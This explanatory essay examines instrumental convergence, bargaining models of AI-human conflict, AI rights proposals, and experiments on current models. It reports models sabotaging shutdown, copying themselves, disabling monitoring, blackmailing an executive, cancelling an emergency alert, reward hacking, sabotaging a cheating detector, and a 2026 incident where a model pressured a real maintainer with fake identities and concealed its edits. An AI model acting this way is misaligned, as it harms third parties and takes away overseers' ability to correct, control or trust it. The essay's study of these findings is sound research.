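Krakovna and Kramar list these conditions as simplifications and ask for research that relaxes them. The hardest to accept is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. It implies that what an agent learned in training is no evidence of what it will value in new situations. But the CoinRun agent went to the end of the new level, not to a random spot, because it had learned something simple that carried over. Even a wrong goal will probably be recognizably related to what the agent learned.

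The theorem also assumes that the agent never encountered shutdown in training. If developers train a system on many cases in which operators stop it, that training constrains how the system values being stopped, so the free swapping of rewards no longer applies. Whether the system would behave the same way in a very different setting then depends on how well its training generalizes.

### Gallow's random desires

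In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what follows if a superintelligent agent's goals are random. He imagines an agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing, and models those desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could turn out. He draws each number at random, independently of the others and without favoring any world. He then asks what Sia is likely to do when faced with a decision if she is perfectly rational.

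His test for a convergent goal is generous. If Sia has n possible actions, an action counts as convergent when she has more than a 1 in n chance of choosing it. With 100 actions, a 2% chance is enough. Even so, he finds only three biases.

Sia leans toward actions that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have one outcome for certain or toss one of two coins, each of which decides between two other outcomes. If the value she places on each outcome is a random number, a coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single number is. If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia takes the certain outcome about 37% of the time, compared with 33% without the bias, and tosses a coin the other 63%.

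She also leans toward keeping her current desires, as Bostrom predicted, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require her to keep them. Finally, she leans toward actions that give her more choices later, which resembles Turner and colleagues' result.

Gallow does not derive the other four goals on Bostrom's list: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Achieving any of these can give an agent more choices later, but it doesn't have to. For example, an agent that seizes a gold mine may have to spend years guarding it, while a poorer agent remains free to go anywhere. Getting rid of people might also reduce Sia's choices because it would leave her fewer agents to interact with, a point Thorstad reports from Gallow's work.

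Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue, and much of the disagreement is about the drawbacks of pursuing useful things. Some people argue that a superintelligence could get rich with hardly any effort. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that getting rich would have few drawbacks for Sia is already assuming something about her desires. This is a good objection to someone who claims to know nothing about those desires, but a weaker one to a prediction about a particular kind of system, such as a trading program whose developers know that it has no preference against running all night.

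Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. The biases can conflict, for example when the action that offers more choices is riskier. Asked about one such decision, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. He has defended his way of sampling desires as the most natural one he could find, and invited critics to propose a better one.

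Real agents tend to value similar outcomes similarly, so their desires about different worlds are not independent. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Desires with this pattern might make resources more useful than Gallow's random desires do, because more of the same resource would keep helping. But we would still need to know which patterns AI systems will have, and we can't learn that by drawing desires at random.

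### When power predicts behavior

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favorable to the idea that power is a convergent goal. Tarsney uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur, and every path leads to a final outcome. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. He makes fewer assumptions than Gallow about how random goals arise. He assumes that no outcome is favored in advance, that any pattern of values is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

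Such an agent is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more. If that position expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money or computing power might expand its options this way, as long as it helps with every goal.

Survival fits as well if, as Tarsney assumes, staying alive requires no sacrifice and a living agent that does nothing leaves the world just as its death would. A living agent could choose to do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do, so it has all of a dead agent's options and usually more. Gallow asks a different question, whether Sia would pursue survival in decisions where these conditions may not hold, so the two don't contradict each other.

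A path can offer more options without being more likely to be chosen. Tarsney describes a choice between two paths. The first leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome X, 1/3 of Y and 1/6 of Z. The second lets the agent choose between two lotteries, in which the chances of X, Y and Z are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path offers more choice, and one of its lotteries is the same as the first path's with the chances of X and Y swapped. But an agent that prefers X to Y takes the first path, and an agent that prefers Y to X takes the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra choice gives the second path no advantage.

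Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what a random agent will choose. His proof uses two kinds of power that are hard to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An easily pleased agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while a demanding agent values one at 1 and three at 0.

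| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 5/6 |
| Demanding | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent wants the veto to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while the demanding agent wants the boost. We can't say which kind of power a random agent would seek without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

This problem matters less when an agent can gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent with absolute power can do at least as well as it could in any other position, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting this much power.

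Whether such an agent would try to gain nearly absolute power depends on what it would give up. Suppose that power is worth 0.99 to it and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 0.4 from not trying, it will try whenever its chance of success is above about 40%. If it expects 0.9, it needs a chance of about 91%. An agent that is doing well under human control, or that faces strong rivals, has much less reason to try. Tarsney thinks that in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power, we may learn fairly little from convergence.

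He leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. If everyone in a group of friends will accept any pizza topping another suggests, each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI system that wanted what people wanted could therefore be very powerful without disempowering anyone.

Even weak biases like those Gallow finds can be worth worrying about if the possible harm is great enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to justify worry. This is a good reason for caution, but his theorems don't give that figure, so it would have to come from evidence about the agent.

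### From random goals to trained systems

Nobody draws an AI system's goals at random, so an action that most possible goals favor isn't necessarily likely. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements of his values favor a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

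A trained system may be less reliable than Thorstad, and a defender can fairly say that we don't know how narrowly training limits its goals. But the number of rearrangements doesn't tell us this either. Suppose training gives a system a goal that favors accepting shutdown with probability q, and otherwise leaves it with a goal drawn evenly from all the rearrangements. If it has n equally good alternatives to shutdown, the probability that it avoids shutdown is

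(1 − q) × n ÷ (n + 1)

With three alternatives and q = 0, this is the familiar 75%. With q = 0.9 it is 7.5%, and increasing the number of alternatives to a thousand raises it only to about 10%. Once there are more than a few alternatives, the result depends almost entirely on q, which the theorems don't specify.

The theorems justify expecting a system to avoid shutdown more often than not if it chooses by long-run outcomes, can foresee and prevent shutdown, and nothing in its training affects how it values being shut down. This prediction doesn't require malice, a survival instinct or perfect rationality. Developers therefore have good reason not to leave a system's attitude to shutdown to chance.

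These results don't show that a system that avoids shutdown will also seize resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture this, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The condition about training is probably false for a chatbot or coding agent trained on human writing and then on many examples of good conduct, because its developers have tried to shape how it responds to being stopped. Only tests of the system can show how far they have succeeded.

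## Whether a system with its own goals would turn against people

A system can stop people from shutting it down without harming anyone, for example by becoming so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. It would have a reason to attack people only if its aims also competed with theirs, it had a real chance of winning, and fighting would serve its aims better than trading with people or leaving them alone.

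An AI can have different goals from people without competing with them. One that wanted only to master Go might never get in anyone's way. But an AI that needs the same electricity as a city competes with it, even without hostility on either side. An AI also competes with its owner if the owner would rather replace it with a more obedient version. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), add that for this to lead to conflict, the AI must be able to reason strategically, since otherwise it would not foresee the replacement or try to prevent it.

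### Yudkowsky on indifference

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI would not have to be hostile to kill everyone, because indifference would be enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. By default, a powerful AI will not care about people even slightly.
2. People use land, energy and materials that the AI could use for its own goal.
3. People are almost never the most efficient way to achieve anything, so the AI will have no reason to keep them for their usefulness.
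4. Therefore an AI powerful enough to take these resources will take them, and people will die as a side effect.

*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, presents the first and third premises as its central points. The words "even slightly" matter a great deal. Suppose sparing the Earth meant giving up one billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. An AI that valued human survival as much as two billionths of those resources would spare the Earth. The argument therefore works only if the AI has almost no concern for people, which is a much stronger claim than that its goals will differ from ours.

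*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the same website, argues, as Dung does, that greater intelligence would not give an AI a reason to start caring about people. But the same reasoning implies that an AI that already cared about people a little would have a reason to keep caring. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such an AI might drop its concern for people while resolving conflicts among its drives. That could happen, but it isn't clear why concern for people would usually be the drive it dropped.

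### Coexistence in nature

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez accepts that an AI's goals might be very different from ours, but thinks it would probably not destroy or subjugate us. He points out that in nature, powerful creatures with conflicting goals usually find a way to coexist.

Sometimes both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, which would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys' presence helps the wolves catch rodents. People could wipe out bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. In other cases it is easier for each side to avoid the other, as with swimmers and jellyfish. Most often the stronger side ignores the weaker, as people ignore plankton.

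Brennan-Marquez anticipates the objection that a superintelligent AI would be unlike any animal. He replies that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them, so ability alone doesn't make destruction more likely. Greater ability might even help cooperation most. He borrows an example from Katja Grace, suggesting that people would gladly pay ants to work in dangerously small spaces if the two species could communicate, as an AI could with us.

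The reply about ability is weaker than it looks. Suppose that destroying a rival takes 100 units of effort and avoiding it takes 10. If new technology cuts these to 1 and 5, both options become easier, but destruction is now the better choice. We may not know which figure would fall faster, but that is no reason to expect the old pattern to continue.

Brennan-Marquez's examples also include many species that people rarely meet. The most relevant cases, in which the stronger side wants what the weaker side has, are less encouraging. He acknowledges that people have devastated rainforest species without any ill will. He also counts domestication as a tolerable outcome, citing Bengal cats, which no longer have to search for food, but many people would consider it a disaster to become pets.

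Mutual benefit is not enough to produce a deal. *Comparative advantage and AI* describes a hypothetical deal in which people offer mosquitoes large quantities of stored blood in exchange for never biting anyone again. Both species would gain, but mosquitoes can't negotiate or keep a promise. An AI could negotiate, so the harder problem would be ensuring that both sides kept their promises.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer notes that his comparison is limited because people and ants both evolved, while people make AI. The other comparisons here have the same limit. We can try to shape an AI's goals before it becomes powerful, which bees could never do with ours.

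### Fearon's bargaining model

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so it is puzzling that they don't settle beforehand. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose that an AI and people dispute 100 units of electricity. The AI would win a fight with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. The AI can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and people can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both. In general, if the AI wins with probability p, and the costs to the AI and to people are a and b as shares of the total, its share can lie anywhere between

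p − a and p + b

The model assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about it, and that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share worth the same on average. It also assumes that they can divide whatever they are fighting over, which Fearon thinks is usually possible. Even when something can't be split, the sides can draw lots for it, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts.

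In the model, each side's losses from fighting are relative to what it could gain. Even small losses count as large if there is little to win, which explains why people don't try to exterminate jellyfish.

A peaceful settlement can still be terrible for the weaker side. If the AI would win with probability 0.99 and each side would lose only 1 unit by fighting, the settlements in the range give the AI 98 to 100 of the 100 units. People would keep at most 2, and if they needed 10 to survive, none of these settlements would save them. Yudkowsky's scenario is the extreme case, in which the AI is certain to win, would lose nothing by fighting, and has no reason to leave people anything.

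### Why bargains fail

If a settlement is always possible, something else must explain why wars happen. Baliga and Sjostrom likewise argue that disputed territory and the balance of power can't explain a war by themselves. Fearon argues that rational sides fail to settle for essentially two reasons: they have private information they are tempted to misrepresent, or they can't commit to keeping an agreement.

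In the electricity dispute, suppose people wrongly believe the AI has only a 0.3 chance of winning. They expect 60 from a fight and will offer the AI at most 40, but it won't accept less than 50. The AI could tell them it is stronger than they think, but a weak AI would have a reason to say the same thing. It could prove its strength by revealing how it would win, but that might help people stop it.

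Even when both sides know everything, people may fight because they can't rely on the AI's promises about later years. Suppose that the 100 units are available every year and that a fight would decide who gets them from then on, with each side losing 10 units a year as a result. The AI would have a 0.2 chance of winning this year and a 0.9 chance from next year on. From next year, it could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 a year from fighting, so people could keep at most 20. If people fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 a year, or 700 over ten years. If they wait, they get at most 100 + 9 × 20 = 280, even if the AI gives them everything in the first year.

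Both sides would do better if the AI promised people 75 units a year for the decade. People would get 750 instead of the 700 they could expect from a fight now, and the AI would get 250 instead of 100. But next year the AI could demand more, and nobody could hold it to its promise. People would therefore attack first, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its growing strength.

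The speed of the change matters. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.25, people could keep up to 85 units a year, and waiting would be worth as much as 865. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several seemingly different kinds of war, including those in which each side fears a surprise attack. If whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.8, striking first is worth 70 to either side, and no division of 100 units can give both of them 70. An equal split would be better for both than attacking each other at the same time, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

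Powell notes that states may also fight because permanently deterring an enemy would use more resources than trying to get rid of it. If people had to use 5 units of resources a year to guard against an AI, and could expect to remove the threat for a total of 40, fighting would use fewer resources than guarding against it for more than eight years. None of this makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient.

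### Salib and Goldstein's proposal

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes the problem of promises worse. An AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would support the owner if it resisted. In their model, each side can either attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. They chose these payoffs for illustration:

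| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects its owner to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but it would benefit the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to revoke the right once it became inconvenient.

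Salib and Goldstein would instead let capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract never to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war could shut down the courts. Small contracts are easier to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and then make another such deal. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side will have earned more than 5,000, which is more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

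Some evidence suggests that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies were roughly equal in ability, and an AI might not stay roughly as capable as us for long.

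The calculation leaves out any discount for later gains. Salib and Goldstein say including one would generally just require more deals, but with a steep enough discount no number of deals would be enough. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. The same holds with a 0.1% chance after each deal that trade will end for good. Larger deals would solve the problem, so the proposal depends heavily on how much people have to offer.

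Peace also depends on trust. Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, each side should attack if it is sure the other will. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side. Trading is then the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while people could still force AI systems to work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would show people were serious.

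Salib and Goldstein assume a prisoner's dilemma and acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. An AI that welcomed correction, as Christiano thinks a well-trained system might, would not treat retraining as an attack.

### How long trade could protect people

People would need something to sell, even to an AI that was better than them at everything. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 instead, because doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power for the search.

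An AI could gain by hiring people only if they don't use up whatever it is short of. People don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to maintain its computers itself and take people's energy as well.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* adds that gains from trade don't protect anyone from theft. Suppose an AI earns 1 unit a day by trading with the owners of a power plant but could earn 1,000 a day by seizing the plant. If a failed attempt would only end the trade, seizing the plant is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above one in 1,000. To deter it, people would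 need some way to make failure much worse for the AI.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could attack without risk and had no use for human labor. They also consider the danger that an AI could use its rights to become that powerful. It might keep the peace while it earned money and bought computers, then attack once people could no longer win. Without those rights, the war would have come earlier, when people might have won.

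Their answer is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, though Salib has argued elsewhere that an AI may have its own reasons to avoid self-improvement. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines and trading bans could deter it. People could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI much more than people. These measures might work while people could still detect violations and enforce the penalties, but a rapid rise in the AI's power would make both harder and give the AI less reason to keep its promises.

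### What hostility would add

Hostility would make a settlement harder to reach, but usually not impossible. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, an AI that cared as much about reducing people's share as about increasing its own would judge each outcome by its own total minus theirs. A fight would be worth 50 − 30 = 20 to it, so it would prefer any split that gave it more than 60. People would still accept any split that gave the AI less than 70, so the range of possible settlements would shrink to between 60 and 70. The range would disappear if the AI cared only about harming people, or if it enjoyed fighting enough to outweigh the costs, an exception that Fearon also makes for states.

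The fear that AI will kill everyone does not depend on hostility. Competing aims are enough if the AI is overwhelmingly powerful and gives people's survival almost no weight. A war between people and a less powerful AI would require only competing aims and a reason for bargaining to fail, such as a rapid shift in power. In such a war, the AI might aim to disable people. This would be hostility in the instrumental sense, but it would result from the conflict and serve no purpose if people stopped being a threat.

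Only the more lurid fears, in which an AI hunts down harmless survivors or keeps hurting people for no gain, require it to have hostility as a final goal. A conflict between an AI's aims and people's aims gives no reason to expect such a goal. A person would have to give it to the AI, or training would have to produce it by accident, and hostile talk from a model would not be enough to show that either had happened.

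## What experiments on current models show

Since late 2024, researchers have repeatedly put language models in situations where resisting shutdown, blackmailing someone or attacking a stranger would help them finish a task. Some models did these things, but the reason is often unclear because three explanations fit the same result. The model may have worked out that the act would serve its goal (instrumental reasoning). It may have imitated the human writing it learned from, in which people and fictional machines fight to survive. Or its instructions may have been so unclear that it thought the misconduct was part of the task.

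Changing the experiment can help separate these explanations. Misconduct that comes from instrumental reasoning should stop when it no longer helps with the goal. A model that imitates stories should misbehave more when the scene resembles one, even if misbehaving doesn't help with its goal. If unclear instructions cause the misconduct, a clear order should stop it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

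In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, began testing whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. It asked models to solve a series of math problems and to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the system down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown. When it had been told to, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

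Palisade's fuller study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), covered thirteen models and counted a model as resisting shutdown if it answered later problems. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A request to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its work lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the model was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Chin, however, puts Grok 4's rate at about 90% under a strengthened instruction. Palisade tried several wordings and put them in different parts of the prompt, which may explain the difference.

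In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test to find out whether ambiguous instructions could explain the resistance. They used a stricter measure, counting Gemini 2.5 Pro as compliant only if it ran the command immediately. When told that it might have to shut down and should allow it, Gemini complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its written reasoning mentioned the unfinished math task and often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was the real puzzle. When the researchers clarified that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

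The researchers made two further changes to test whether the models valued survival for its own sake. In one, they kept the clear instructions but told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. In the other, they restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time in both tests. If Gemini's true rate of resistance were 0.3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs, so any wish to survive was very weak in this setting.

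Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had misunderstood what people wanted and were not pursuing their own agenda. But unclear instructions and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations here. The instructions left open whether the math or the shutdown mattered more, and the models that resisted put the task first, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Instrumental reasoning also predicts the models' compliance after the task was finished, since staying on no longer helped. The models' compliance with the clear order shows that they gave instructions more weight than their reason to stay on. A harder test would be to train a goal into a model and then give it an equally clear order to stop. Ambiguity could not explain any resistance in that test.

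Palisade's researchers suspect that models resist shutdown partly because of training on math and programming, which rewards right answers and may teach a model to get around obstacles. Soares similarly argues that finishing long tasks requires persistence. The researchers also found more resistance when they told models that they would never run again. Instrumental reasoning explains this poorly, because shutdown makes the current task fail whether or not the model will run again. The model looks more like it is imitating how people write about death, and researchers could test this by describing the same permanent shutdown in dull technical language.

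Thorstad thinks this evidence is too weak to support fears of catastrophe. The test involved no significant harm and used only one kind of task. Most of the resistance that survived an explicit instruction came from Grok 4, and DeepMind's clearer wording eliminated resistance in the models DeepMind tried. All of this is true, and it is reassuring about systems whose operators foresee the conflict and write a rule for it, but less so about the many conflicts nobody foresees, because without a rule, three of the most capable models of the time resisted about nine times in ten. Palisade has since seen some resistance in a robot too, and Chin reports that permission to shut down reduced it but did not eliminate it.

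Instructions mattered just as much in an earlier study. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of these tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1%. Apollo designed the tests to find out whether the model could scheme at all, so the percentages don't estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

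A 2026 study from the University of California points more clearly toward imitation. Its models acted to protect other models from shutdown, and did so more often when they knew other models were present. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the models may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", perhaps learned from human writing about protecting loved ones and strangers. Saving another model doesn't help a model with its own task unless the other model is contributing to that task. Repeating the test with a second model that obstructs the task would help separate the two explanations. A model reasoning instrumentally would have reason to let operators shut the second model down, while a model imitating human sympathy might still save it.

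### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers had removed less harmful ways of protecting the goal. When the firm's new aims also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%.

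In a still more contrived version, the executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs, which is hostility in the instrumental sense.

Lynch and colleagues then removed parts of the scenario. With neither a conflict of goals nor a threat of replacement, the models hardly ever resorted to blackmail. When they kept the threat but gave the model no particular goal, most models still resorted to blackmail, even though, according to the emails, the replacement would have the same priorities. Bostrom's point about copies implies that a model acting only to keep its work going should have had little reason to resist such a successor.

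In their written reasoning in these runs, some models didn't trust the assurance about the successor. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so losing them must be bad for it. A few simply stated that self-preservation was critical, or cited an ethical rule that nobody had given them. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a wish to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the setup.

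Imitation may also have played a large part. The emails contained little besides a secret, a deadline and a villain, so the obvious way to continue was as a thriller would. Researchers could test this by placing the same facts among thousands of dull messages and leaving some harmless options open. A capable model that was reasoning instrumentally would then try the harmless options first.

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is some evidence against the view that the models were merely playing along with a story, because a model doing that might be expected to attempt blackmail more often when it thought the scenario was a test. But the researchers didn't control which of the two the model wrote, so something else about those runs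 might have affected both its judgment and its conduct.

Chin reports that an explicit instruction not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the misconduct but did not end it. Unclear instructions therefore explain less of the behavior here than in the math test. Lynch and colleagues had not seen similar behavior in real use.

### Hostility after narrow training

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found models that talked about harming people when it served no purpose, unlike a model that blackmails an executive to stay in operation. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about people, power or violence.

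The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or what it thought of humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, it recommended that AI enslave people. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on flawed code, but this time the user asked for the flaws for a computer security class. That copy did not become hostile. The code taught the same skill in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant, which was betraying the user in the first set and helping in the second. The hostile model also differed from one that had only lost its safety training, since it still refused most harmful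 requests. In another version, the model wrote flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. It also became hostile only when the phrase appeared, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

The leading explanation is that the model learned a persona, meaning a character whose traits go together. To predict text by millions of authors, a model has to represent many kinds of speaker, including cruel and dishonest ones. Developers then train it to answer as a helpful assistant, but the other characters remain available. Training on new examples in which the assistant secretly harms users can teach the model a narrow habit of writing flawed code, or it can make the model act more like the sort of character who would do such a thing. The second change may be simpler because the model already represents that character, and it also gives the model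 the character's other views.

Researchers at OpenAI found direct evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025). They separated the model's internal activity into recurring patterns and looked for those that had grown stronger during the harmful training. One pattern was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a hostile model less hostile. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior.

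Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful examples. In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues investigated whether ordinary training could have the same effect by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, as a student does by altering the answer sheet. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on exercises from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on.

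The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims behind acceptable ones. Ordinary safety training with conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

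When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, the model cheated just as much, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This matches the result of Betley and colleagues' security class experiment. In both cases, training on an act led to wider misconduct mainly when the act counted as a betrayal rather than something the model had permission to do.

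The best explanation for the results of these two studies is that the model was imitating a character it had learned. Nobody asked it to be hostile, and its hostile answers gained it nothing, so instrumental reasoning explains them poorly. The sabotage is less clear, because a model that wanted to cheat would have a reason to weaken a cheating detector. If the model also sabotaged work unrelated to its own cheating, that would favor the learned-character explanation.

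This is the nearest thing so far to spontaneous hostility in a language model. A small amount of training made a friendly model hostile without changing its abilities, so the hostility did not come from intelligence, which is what we would expect if the orthogonality thesis is true. The model also gave harmless answers four times out of five and announced its intentions in the fifth, which a system whose final goal was to harm people would be unlikely to do. But a model that plays a hostile character only some of the time could still do real damage if it had access to tools.

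### The July 2026 test in Britain

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, as it normally did when measuring a model's full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, the models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They took 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, a figure also given in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

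In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It created false identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the conduct severe.

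Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI also found that in some runs a mistake in the prompt had led the model to conclude that there was no solution within the rules. The instructions were clearly part of the problem, but they don't fully explain it, because in other runs the model had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still went outside it.

The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. If that had been an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation of the original events. During a long task, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added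 up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue. The clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So it could give the right answer when asked and then continue the attack when it returned to work. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

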